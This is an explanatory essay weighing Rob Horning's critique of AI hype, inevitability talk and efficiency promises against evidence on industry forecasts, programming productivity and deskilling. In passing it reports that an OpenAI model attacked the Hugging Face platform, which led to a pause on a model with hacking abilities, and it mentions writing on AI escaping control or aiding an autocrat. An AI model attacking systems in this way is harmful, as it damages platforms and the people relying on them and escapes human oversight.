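# Rob Horning's critique of AI hype and of the claim that AI is inevitable

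## Who is Rob Horning, and what does he mean by ideology?

Rob Horning is an essayist who writes about media, technology and consumer culture. One of his main subjects in recent years has been generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or video from patterns in large collections of human work. He criticises the promises companies make about these systems and the habits of mind he thinks they encourage in users. He calls much of this ideological, a word with a long history on the political left and more than one meaning.

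### Career and method

Horning came to technology from English literature. He wrote reviews and a column about consumerism, *Marginal Utility*, for the online culture magazine PopMatters. According to his contributor page there, *Rob Horning*, he began a doctorate on eighteenth-century commercial fiction and book reviews, but lost interest and was drawn to the social theory, economics and sociology he was reading outside his field. He kept the column's title for a blog at The New Inquiry, a magazine of essays where he was executive editor, and he also edited Real Life, a magazine about technology. He now writes a newsletter, Internal Exile, which Reletter's directory entry *Internal exile* lists as a weekly "about technology, art, philosophy" with 359 issues.

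Two of the ideas in Horning's writing on AI are much older than ChatGPT. In The New Inquiry's *Rob Horning*, a list of his work, the summary line for his November 2014 essay on social media describes self-expression as "the internalization of social authority". In other words, people who think they are showing their true selves online are learning to want what the platform rewards. The summary line for his December 2016 review of Peter Frase's book *Four Futures* ties the flourishing of fascism to "a sense of inevitability". An editor may have written both lines, but they fit what Horning has written since.

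Horning's essays tend to start with something small and recent. One opens with a survey by the streaming company Deezer, in which 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated songs from a human-made one. In another, he argues that "slop" videos (cheap AI-made clips) serve first of all as advertisements for AI companies. He then usually turns to an earlier social theorist.

*Reciprocal human investment* (Horning, 2024) is a good example of this approach. Horning starts from the warnings, common since ChatGPT appeared, that machine-made text will soon swamp everything. His example is a magazine article by Lincoln Michel, who had watched a Google demonstration in which AI summarised emails that nobody had read and then drafted the replies. Michel extrapolated to inboxes full of messages that no human had written, and to AI reviews of AI novels that no one buys. Horning thinks this worry depends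 on assuming that inboxes, feeds and search results were still working for their users, when in his view advertising and spam took them over long ago. Generative AI, he writes, has "helped us pretend" that automated communication is a threat still to come. He then borrows the anthropologist David Graeber's phrase "bullshit job", meaning work that even the worker thinks pointless, and suggests that Michel's fear turns the whole of culture into one. By this point the essay is mainly about the picture of communication as a chore, and hardly about the Google product.

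Horning explains the reasoning behind this method in an undated post, *The reified mind*. He writes that many worthy critics study what AI systems can do, but that a reader can also learn from the classic critics of capitalism, because business puts every technology to the same ends "regardless of whatever a particular technology can supposedly do". His argument does not depend on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, so a better model does not refute it. However, the argument offers little help in working out what difference a better model makes. Horning also does not keep to his premise entirely. In the same post he mentions, in parentheses, MIT research in which 95% of businesses found no boost to profits from the technology. That finding is about how useful the systems were to firms at one moment, and it can go out of date even if his theory does not.

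### The terms he relies on

His vocabulary is partly technical and partly Marxist. A large language model, or LLM, is a generative AI system for text, and the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, correcting it after each error, and then train it further to answer questions. *AI as Social Technology* describes LLMs as "remarkably good generative statistical models of human language", including computer code. They began as an improvement in machine translation and within a few years came to be regarded as the "royal road to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

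Horning distrusts even the label "AI". In an early post called "Doom loopism", quoted by the sociologist Mark Carrigan in *An accelerationist response to generative AI* (2023), he wrote that the term is "really more of a reference to scale". In his view, the main change was that "massively capitalized firms" now had enough data and computing power to run such models. This emphasis is debatable, since the 2017 research that led to today's LLMs was a technical advance in its own right, but it explains why Horning talks so much about capital when he writes about software.

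Capital is wealth invested to produce more wealth and, by extension, the owners and firms that must seek that return. Horning writes that capital is "always compelled" to use technology as it does. Executives' private opinions therefore matter little in his argument, because they have to show investors a return on the data centres whatever they believe.

Horning thinks LLMs turn language into a commodity, something made to be bought and sold, whose value lies in what it exchanges for. A loaf baked for sale, unlike one baked for the family, is a commodity, and its baker need never meet whoever eats it. Similarly, LLMs offer finished sentences for some economic purpose, with no apparent need for a person who means them. Horning takes the idea from the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who used the word "reification" for the way relations between people come to look like things with a life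 of their own.

### Two senses of ideology

Ideology, in a sense that fits Horning's essays, means the ideas and habits that make an arrangement serving particular interests look natural or unavoidable. He does not define the word in *The reified mind*, where he applies it to two rather different things.

Horning sometimes uses "ideology" to mean a false belief that serves an interest. For example, he predicts that an "ideological campaign against conversation" will intensify. It would move from defending relationships with chatbots to describing human relationships as inefficient, then as dangerously chaotic, and finally as a menace to the established order. The firms that sell chatbots would benefit, but anyone who came to believe these claims could still be persuaded otherwise with reasons and counterexamples.

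At other times he means a habit that a product trains into its users. In the same post he calls the chatbot an "ideological training module", which people can engage with directly and even enjoy for the flattery or the sense of mastery. This training works without anyone asserting anything. For example (not one of Horning's), someone who thinks every AI executive is a fraud may still ask a chatbot to word an apology to a colleague because it is quicker. After a year of this, they may find it a nuisance to write one unaided. Proving the executives wrong would not change the habit, because it never depended on believing them.

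The two senses call for different evidence. To show that a belief is ideological in the first sense, a critic has to show that it is false and that somebody profits from it. For the second sense, ideology as a habit, the critic needs to know what happens to people who use chatbots for months or years. *The reified mind* offers an analogy with factory work but no measurements of these effects.

Horning predicted a campaign that would openly attack human relationships. What companies have put out so far allows only a limited check, but the match is poor. In July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran a video advertisement for its vision of AI. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reports that the advertisement praised human company, rejecting the idea that "AI will make us less connected" and telling viewers that Meta was "betting on people". A reader who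 accepts Horning's premises might reply that an assistant which promises to improve your relationships already treats them as something to manage. But this is an inference from his argument, and treating relationships that way is much milder than the open attack he predicted.

### What company leaders have promised

The heads of the largest AI companies have made many statements of the kind Horning criticises. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began his 10 June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) with the words, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back. "Takeoff" is the industry's word for a period in which AI improves very fast, partly by speeding up the research that produces it. The goal described in the essay is superintelligence, AI that exceeds human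 ability.

Altman expected 2026 to bring systems "that can figure out novel insights", and thought 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away, but that the world would be getting so much richer that governments could consider policies they never could before. Near the end he said "intelligence too cheap to meter" was "well within grasp". He used "likely" and "may" about particular years and named safety problems that someone has to solve, but he did not hedge about the general direction, which he described as a single smooth curve that humanity is already climbing.

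Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published his own manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. He wrote that "in the next few years, people will be able to use superintelligence", then made six promises, each beginning with "Everyone will". They include a personal agent working day and night, a tutor "with a PhD in every subject", and free or affordable access to it all. To reassure readers, he argues that people have feared being left behind at every great technological advance, and that each time the gains in wealth, health and freedom eventually spread to more of them.

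Zuckerberg leaves open who will have access to superintelligence and what people will direct it towards, which he calls a defining question of the age. He also allows that the effect on jobs depends on which kind of AI gets ahead. But he treats it as settled that superintelligence will arrive soon, so the remaining choice is largely between suppliers. In his account, institutions will gain power over individuals if the labs that build for companies and governments lead, and individuals will gain power if Meta's principles do.

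Both men were adding to an established genre. The Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon* traces it back through Altman's essays of 2021 and 2024 and "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The genre also includes warnings. In 2015 Altman described superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in January 2026 Amodei published a long account of how AI might escape control or help an autocrat seize power. The hopeful and alarming essays share the premise that AI is about to change nearly everything.

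### Three questions to keep apart

Horning asks who gains from a forecast. That question is separate from whether the forecast is accurate and whether people could refuse the outcome, so a forecast that is good for business may still be true.

It is easy to see what Meta would gain from Zuckerberg's manifesto. Platformer's columnist observes that its policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests": faster approval for data centres, looser limits on training data while the company fights lawsuits over the works it trained on, and legal protection for training its models on the output of rivals' models. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that "balance of power" occurs 23 times and "advertising" not at all, although advertising brought in the $59.36 billion of quarterly revenue that pays for Meta's computing. Critics can have interests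 too, and the Platformer columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors. This is relevant, but it does not make the list of Meta's interests less correct.

Accuracy has to be checked case by case, as Altman's essay shows. He had a commercial interest in predicting that AI would produce new insights in 2026, and his prediction was right. In a note of 20 November in *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) admired the mathematician Levent Alpöge's announcement of a proof, found with the help of AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Altman's sentence about the event horizon has no date and names no result, so no event could show it to be wrong. Most of its force comes from the suggestion that turning back is already impossible.

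An accurate forecast does not show whether people could refuse the outcome, which depends on power and choice. Altman and Zuckerberg are predicting what their own companies will help to build, so their forecasts are partly statements of intent. Some of the people building AI would like to go slower. Platformer reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including a Meta vice president, called on the US government to develop a framework for slowing AI development. The following month, OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, after another OpenAI model had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman described the pause as a short delay and said the company was still working to make Astra generally available.

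## Why does Horning reject the claim that AI is inevitable, and is he right?

Horning argues against the claim that AI is inevitable in several essays, the earliest from 2023. He thinks that calling the technology unstoppable obscures both the firms that choose to pay for it and how far advertising and automation had spoiled online life before ChatGPT. He is convincing on how such talk serves those firms, but much less convincing when he treats AI's capabilities as a side issue.

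### Invention or money?

In "Doom loopism", which Carrigan quotes, Horning remarks that "AI" refers more to the scale of rich firms' resources than to any new invention. Horning doesn't link this to inevitability in the quoted passage, but if spending drives AI, its future depends on budgets that boards, lenders and governments can cut. Stopping it wouldn't require the whole world to forget something, as it would if a discovery drove it.

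The evidence on invention has gone against Horning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, has been the main source of their gains in ability in recent years. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation it used. He has a reason to credit his own researchers, but an outside estimate also points to rapid algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year, or about a thirty-sixth over two years.

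Part of Horning's point still holds, because Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which require chips, so money still strongly affects who makes the discoveries. But rapid gains in efficiency make AI harder to stop than Horning implies in "Doom loopism". Once a better method is widely known, a smaller firm can match last year's best model with a fraction of the original compute, even if the largest companies have frozen their budgets.

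### The flood that had already come

In *Reciprocal human investment*, his answer to Lincoln Michel, Horning is impatient with people who warn that AI will bring a flood, "as if we weren't already underwater". He thinks spam and advertising took over inboxes and feeds long ago, and even suggests that machine-made text may make ordinary advertising seem charmingly nostalgic and handmade by comparison.

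Horning's main objection is that the warnings blame AI. He says Michel writes "as though generative AI's capabilities will compel all of us" to treat culture as pointless work, when people were already avoiding one another's messages. He adds that machine-made text creates a "retroactive illusion" about the meaningful interactions people have lost, a fantasy of a purer communication they must recover.

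Warnings that AI will swamp all of culture can help sell it, because they imply that the product is enormously powerful. This is an inference from the essay, and Horning does not put it that way. The warnings also place the harm in the future, so nobody has to answer for the state of the internet now. A company can even agree with them and offer a remedy. In the demonstration that worried Michel, Google promoted such a remedy, an assistant to read the emails that people no longer wanted to read.

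Generative AI can still worsen problems that existed before it. It lets one person produce thousands of different messages, each fitted to its recipient, whereas older spam mostly repeated a template. Carrigan, who admires "Doom loopism", has a similar reservation. He agrees that people overstate claims of cultural disintegration, but does not think that is a reason to dismiss them.

Horning does not stay calm himself, either. Early in the essay he says that his first reaction to AI books with AI reviewers is indifference, since "No one is going to force me to engage with any of it". By the end, he says that people lack the resources to stop chatbots from "continually haranguing us from all corners". This is also a prediction of a flood, and it is hard to reconcile with his initial indifference.

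### Slop as advertising

In the post "There are too many waterfalls here", Horning claims that slop videos are mainly advertisements for AI companies. In the opening lines, which Reletter reproduces, he supports this with remarks by Sam Altman that he calls preposterous. On this view, it hardly matters whether anyone enjoys a particular clip. Each clip shows viewers, some of them investors, what the company's models can do, and a feed full of clips makes more such videos look like the natural next step.

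But an advertisement can be accurate. In *Slop implies capability*, Andy Masley argues that calling these systems "glorified autocomplete" no longer helps anyone predict what they can do once they can produce photorealistic video of anyone in any situation a user can describe. He also notes that an AI app was briefly the most downloaded short-video app, ahead of TikTok and Instagram. His point is compatible with Horning's, since a good demonstration is usually good advertising. But the downloads suggest that many people wanted to make or watch the clips, so advertising cannot be the whole explanation.

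The later history of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, supports Horning more strongly. *The 'AI slop' backlash kills Sora* (2026), a column of 27 March, reports that OpenAI had shut down the product, which reviewers once called a trailblazer. The headline blames public dislike of slop, but companies also close products because they cost too much, so the closure alone does not show how much the backlash counted. Still, many people in film had treated Sora as a threat to their jobs. The column recalls that the filmmaker Tyler Perry cancelled the expansion of his Atlanta studio after watching an early demonstration. Sora therefore affected an investment in film-making before it had replaced any film crew, which gives Horning a strong example of a demonstration working as an advertisement for a particular future.

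It is only one product, though. OpenAI could withdraw Sora, but nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to generate video.

### Who gets to decide

Horning's 2023 post "Paralogisms of AI" connects chatbots with politics. It begins with the technology reporter Benj Edwards, who heard that Bing's chatbot was inventing details of its chats with other users and called it "a cultural atom bomb primed to explode". Horning's less dramatic worry, in a passage quoted by a reader in the comments, is that LLMs encourage the idea that people need not negotiate between conflicting interests, or that a machine can resolve the conflict "statistically or mathematically". He writes that they make it seem "like politics could be unnecessary".

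For example, tenants and landlords disagree about rent control partly because they stand to gain or lose different things. A chatbot can summarise both positions fairly, and the summary may be useful, but it doesn't bring the two sides to an agreement. To extend Horning's argument a little, a forecast that AI is inevitable can similarly leave disagreements unresolved, because people who believe the outcome is settled have no reason to bargain over it.

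Other critics make this argument directly about AGI and superintelligence. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI arriving soon is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI's effects on society. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, goes further in a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he writes that people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built" and concede, without noticing, that a small group of technologists should determine the future. He adds that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it.

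O'Sullivan also says that the forecast of superintelligence has "very little to do with any scientific consensus". He had a point, but the consensus proved unreliable. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of those problems.

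The industry's leaders have also become weaker examples of people who say AI is inevitable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They say a much better future with AI "is not guaranteed" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

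Some of the proposals are fairly specific. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. Each lab would commit to stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to reach an agreed milestone. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss this way, but he published Anthropic's figures in reply and wants shared measures. People who thought the pace was beyond anyone's control would have little reason to work on such proposals.

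A sceptic can answer that proposals are easy to make. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of the company's research AI now performs, and says that these figures would probably change if labs coordinated on pacing. This suggests that Anthropic does not expect to slow down much by itself. That follows from Horning's premises, since a firm that slows down alone risks losing money and customers to its rivals. But on this account the obstacle is competition, which governments have often restrained by making every firm follow the same rule.

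### Self-interested forecasts that came true

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of predictions with events and found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. If they made forecasts mainly to attract money, one might expect much more exaggeration. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much slower progress than occurred, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. By Todd's reckoning, a reader who allowed six to 18 months for whatever company leaders promised within six would have done pretty well.

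Some forecasts were much too low. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's guess, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also reports an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in "AI 2027", a scenario of very rapid progress towards AGI.

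Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and the results partly vindicate him. But he also reports his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. A bigger limitation is that he can only score claims that include a number or a date, which leaves out much of the grander language about humanity's future.

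Todd's results are a serious problem for anyone who concludes from Horning that the forecasts were merely sales talk. They do less to undermine Horning's own claim about whom the forecasts serve, because a company can profit from a true prediction, perhaps more than from a false one, and the revenue figures suggest that these companies did. The results also mostly cover what AI can do and what people pay for it. Todd says that large effects on GDP and employment have not appeared, and that he and most other forecasters did not expect them to by now. So far, the leaders' predictions about the technology have therefore held up much better than their promises of a transformed economy.

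### Does it matter what AI can do?

Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, complained in December 2024 that many sceptics took comfort in the idea that AI was fake or useless and so ignored what it could already do. The newsletter Understanding AI describes such sceptics, who think AI is "not just overhyped but practically useless", as being at the opposite end from people who expect human-level AI soon. The evidence against them has grown since Newton wrote. A Platformer column on Zuckerberg's manifesto mentions an unreleased Anthropic model that made substantial progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis after an employee with no formal mathematical training asked it to try and told it to believe in itself.

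Horning is not quite in this camp. *The reified mind* does not mention Newton, but its premise that capital puts every technology to the same ends answers the complaint. Horning describes those ends as "reshaping the production process and the consciousness of those caught within it". On this view, a sceptic can accept everything Newton says about what AI can do and still object to it just as strongly.

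The answer explains companies' motives but is much weaker at explaining the consequences of what they do. Suppose a hospital chain buys one program to schedule its nurses and another to read its scans, both to save money. If the second program finds tumours that radiologists miss, some patients will live who would have died. Nobody can work out that difference between the programs from the chain's reasons for buying them. A model's capabilities can even change what a company does. OpenAI briefly paused some of its work on Astra because of what the model could do.

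AGI is the hardest case for Horning's premise. Neither *Reciprocal human investment* nor *The reified mind* discusses it, but he would probably say that AGI would belong to somebody, and that who owned it would matter more than when it arrived. He might add that forecasts of AGI already help companies raise money. But his formula depends on workers remaining inside the production process, where business can reshape their minds. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work might leave most of them outside it, with no wages or bargaining power. Whether AI can become that capable therefore matters enormously to the people Horning is worried about.

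Horning's reply also risks replacing one inevitability with another. If capital is "always compelled" to use technology in the same way, the outcome seems as fixed as the one executives promise, and worse. In *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative*, Josh Brake offers a useful term, "weak inevitability", for a future that is very likely as long as the dominant forces in the present system stay in place. He thinks many predictions about AI are of this kind, although people present them as certain whatever anyone does. Brake believes there is no going back on generative AI, so he is arguing about the systems around it.

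Horning's position looks like weak inevitability too. He begins one of his bleaker predictions about language with "If tech companies and their sponsors have their way", which allows that they may not. In "Doom loopism" he suggested that a glut of AI content could "heighten the contradictions" in the media and expose weaknesses that people would then have to address. Carrigan welcomed this as an alternative to the "weary passivity" of much writing about late capitalism.

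If the compulsion comes from capitalism itself, a great deal would have to change to end it. An audit rule or a limit on training can look trivial by comparison, and a reader could easily finish *The reified mind* as resigned as any believer in the event horizon. The pacing proposals could test whether the compulsion is that strong. If rival labs accepted a common limit and kept to it even when it cost them a lot of money, "always compelled" would be too strong.

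## What is wrong, on Horning's account, with promises of efficiency?

AI companies promise superintelligence, and they also make the more modest promise that their products will save people time. Horning objects to this too, and his main example predates ChatGPT.

### Smart Compose and abstract labour

In May 2018 Google added Smart Compose to Gmail, a feature that suggests ways to finish a sentence as someone types it. The product manager Lambert (2018), in *SUBJECT*, promised help with greetings, closings and the common phrases in between. That October, Google's *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages* said the feature saved people from typing more than a billion characters a week. An executive repeated the figure at a launch event, but VentureBeat's *Gmail's Smart Compose will soon support Spanish, French, Italian, and Portuguese* (2018) judged that none of the numbers Google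 shared that day were "particularly significant".

In the version of the claim that Horning quotes in *Reciprocal human investment*, Google added that a billion characters would fill 1,000 copies of *The Lord of the Rings*. Horning calls this "a bizarre statistic" because it seems to treat imaginative writing as typing, and to assume that people can immediately put the effort they save on one document into a more rewarding one. But typing less of an email does not by itself get anyone further into writing a novel.

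Horning thinks the statistic rests on a view of communication as "abstract labor", Marx's term for work treated as interchangeable effort, whoever does it and whatever it is about. A translation agency that pays by the word, for example, treats a love poem and a washing-machine manual as different amounts of the same work. Horning describes abstract labor as "intrinsically empty and fungible", something that anyone or anything could perform and that has no purpose except to become more efficient. He contrasts it with a reciprocal exchange, in which people work out what they have in common. If writing to a friend were abstract labor, there would be no reason to do it yourself once a machine could do it more cheaply.

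Horning finds the same view of messages in gloomier predictions. Since autocomplete appeared, critics have warned that people will point their AI assistants at each other "like mirrors", so that one writes emails for the other to summarise and answer. Lincoln Michel's warning about a flood is another example. Google and Michel both assume that a message is a chore, but they disagree about whether automating it is good.

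Horning writes that automation "deskills the tasks" people still have to perform, making them "more rote, depleting, and mind-numbing", rather than freeing people for meaningful ones. He expects people to have more of these tasks to do, to find less meaning in them, and to see the skills they need to communicate with one another erode. His example is the pieceworkers in an exposé by Josh Dzieza. They train future AI systems by clicking yes or no on an endless series of text fragments stripped of context, and the work involves no communication with anyone.

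The pieceworkers are weak evidence for Horning's argument. Labelling text for AI companies is a new job that did not develop out of writing emails, and a Gmail user who accepts a suggested sign-off does not become a pieceworker. The example shows that automation can create dull work somewhere, which is a smaller claim than Horning's.

Horning makes three independent claims against promises of efficiency. He thinks that efficiency is the wrong measure of communication and that automation deskills people. In *The reified mind* he adds that the promised profits have not arrived.

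### Is efficiency the wrong measure?

The effort of writing is clearly part of what some messages convey. A condolence letter shows that the sender took time to think about the dead person, so one that software produced in four seconds is worse even if the words are identical. But a message moving a meeting to three o'clock succeeds if everyone turns up on time, however it was written.

Smart Compose mainly offered to save people from typing stock phrases. At 200 characters a minute, saving a billion characters a week saves its users about 83,000 hours of typing in total, and probably few of them would want to go back to doing that typing themselves. The obvious reply to Horning is that time saved on an unwanted task is a real gain to the person who saves it, even if they spend it watching television. Google's comparison with Tolkien was silly, but that gain doesn't depend on it.

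There is also evidence that the savings can be large. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* describes a 2023 experiment in which access to ChatGPT cut the time workers needed for writing assignments by 40% and raised the quality of the results by 18%. The assignments included cover letters and "delicate emails", but MIT News notes that they did not require context such as a customer's preferences. An experiment like this can measure the quality of an email's text, but not how the email affects the relationship between two people, which is the part Horning cares about.

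Workers themselves seem to make a similar distinction. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report on how businesses use generative AI, asked users whether they would give various tasks to AI or to a junior colleague. 70% chose AI for drafting emails, but users preferred humans by nine to one for complex, long-term work. Most interviewees welcomed having tedious tasks automated, as long as their data stayed secure and the results were measurable.

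Horning could answer that his theory predicts that most people will see email as a chore. A survey of preferences can't settle this, because his claim is about where the preferences come from. But people disliked answering routine email long before a chatbot could do it for them, so AI can hardly be the original cause of that dislike.

### Does automation deskill?

Horning predicts both that jobs will require less skill and that people will lose skills they have. The evidence on each prediction is different.

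The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues normally check before accepting. The paper estimates that by April 2026 developers were producing 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, but 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The extra work was not especially routine, which counts against Horning's prediction that automation leaves people with the dull parts.

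The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment, but this looks much more like Dzieza's pieceworkers clicking yes or no than anything in Gmail does.

AI can also leave people with more to do. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) summarises an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI made employees more productive but did not reduce their work. The researchers warned that workers could face pressure and burnout if employers come to expect the higher output. Horning's phrase about having to do more of these tasks fits this company quite well.

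Whether people lose skill is harder to establish, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after doctors began using AI that points out possible growths. They looked only at the 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

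The study can't show that the AI caused this, though it would be alarming if it did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, did not fall significantly. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such effect in 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% in unassisted procedures afterwards. The last figure was not significantly different from the first, so the trial showed neither a loss of skill nor a lasting gain.

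Those systems recognise images and don't write anything. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is a little closer to Horning's subject. It reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated AI assistant available for part of the time. People asked for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone, though some of them may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. The finding about cost still matters for a tool like Smart Compose, which offers suggestions before anyone has asked.

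The puzzle study concludes that how much people keep thinking for themselves matters more than whether they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise argues, from an experiment with LLM assistants, that deskilling depends on "how people interact with" the AI. If so, Horning is wrong to treat deskilling as an inevitable effect of automation. He could reply, consistently with his premises, that a firm selling speed has little reason to build a tool that makes people practise. That position seems stronger than his original one, because it attributes the problem to a design that companies could change. None of these studies followed people's writing over months or years, so they don't test his prediction about the ability to communicate.

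### The 95% figure

Horning cites an MIT finding that 95% of businesses got no profit boost from AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, the same report for which researchers asked workers about drafting emails. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, all in the first half of 2025.

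The 95% failure figure refers to AI tools built for a particular business task, not to chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Challapally and colleagues, 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% counted as failures therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into the tools. Of those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. The figures for general-purpose chatbots were much better, with 50% of organisations having piloted one and 40% having implemented one successfully.

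The definition of success also shifts. In one place it means that users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix it means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the team looked for financial returns six months after the pilot. The team concedes that six months may be too short for complex systems and that its figures come from individual interviews, not company accounts. BigDATAwire criticised the report for explaining so little about how it reached its headline number.

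Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, adds that NANDA, the MIT project behind the report, develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents and so might gain from a finding that existing tools don't work. He saw no sign that this interest had skewed the results. He also takes the report to show that companies, not the technology, were at fault. This is only half right, since the main problem described in the report is that most of the tools could not remember feedback or adapt to their users.

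For these reasons, the 95% figure is a poor basis for any general claim about AI, and Horning's wording overstates the evidence. But if treating communication as abstract labour is a mistake, it would still be a mistake at a company that made a lot of money from it.

### Much more code, a little more software

The newer evidence on programming looks much more favourable to AI at first sight. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Each active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the months before the order to double output, and 44.3 by April 2026. The changes also got larger, which suggests that people weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

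Only part of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because they consider the company unusually favourable, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. They also stress that counting pull requests does not measure the value of the added code.

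Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to measuring that. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, developers recorded 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes programmers save as they go. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the finished versions other people can install.

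Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the fact that people still have to review, test and launch what AI has written. They estimate that, without more of those people's time, even unlimited machine-written code would raise final output by only a finite amount. The number of new apps in the big app stores did grow, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or users haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

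They found that autocomplete, the nearest equivalent to Smart Compose in programming, came with 228% more lines of code but only 10% more releases. Counting typed characters would have exaggerated the benefit more than twentyfold. Horning objected to Google's statistic on philosophical grounds, but there was a good economic objection as well.

Even so, 30% more releases is a substantial gain, and the study leaves out internal business software, which companies like the one He and colleagues studied depend on. The data in both studies also end in the first half of 2026, and the human bottleneck may loosen. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The claim that the gains do not arrive is therefore wrong for programming, although the gains are much smaller by the time they reach users. The evidence is less clear for other kinds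 of work. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that AI is spreading to more parts of businesses, but that most organisations have yet to see significant results.

### Whose productivity?

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer ask who benefits when the gains do arrive. In passages from their book *Why We Fear AI*, quoted in Working Library's *Ten times*, they argue that productivity gains are "deeply interwoven" with two other purposes: automating the supervision of workers, and lowering wages by widening the pool of people who can do a job. They retell the industry fable of the "10x engineer", who supposedly adds ten times the value of a normal one. In their version, the added value is the wages the company no longer pays the other nine engineers.

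A Working Library adds that deskilling can happen to a whole community. A copywriter may keep all her skills and still earn less because so many other people can now produce passable copy. Tests of individual ability would not detect this, so her pay would fall even if the colonoscopy trials and puzzle experiments all found no loss of skill.

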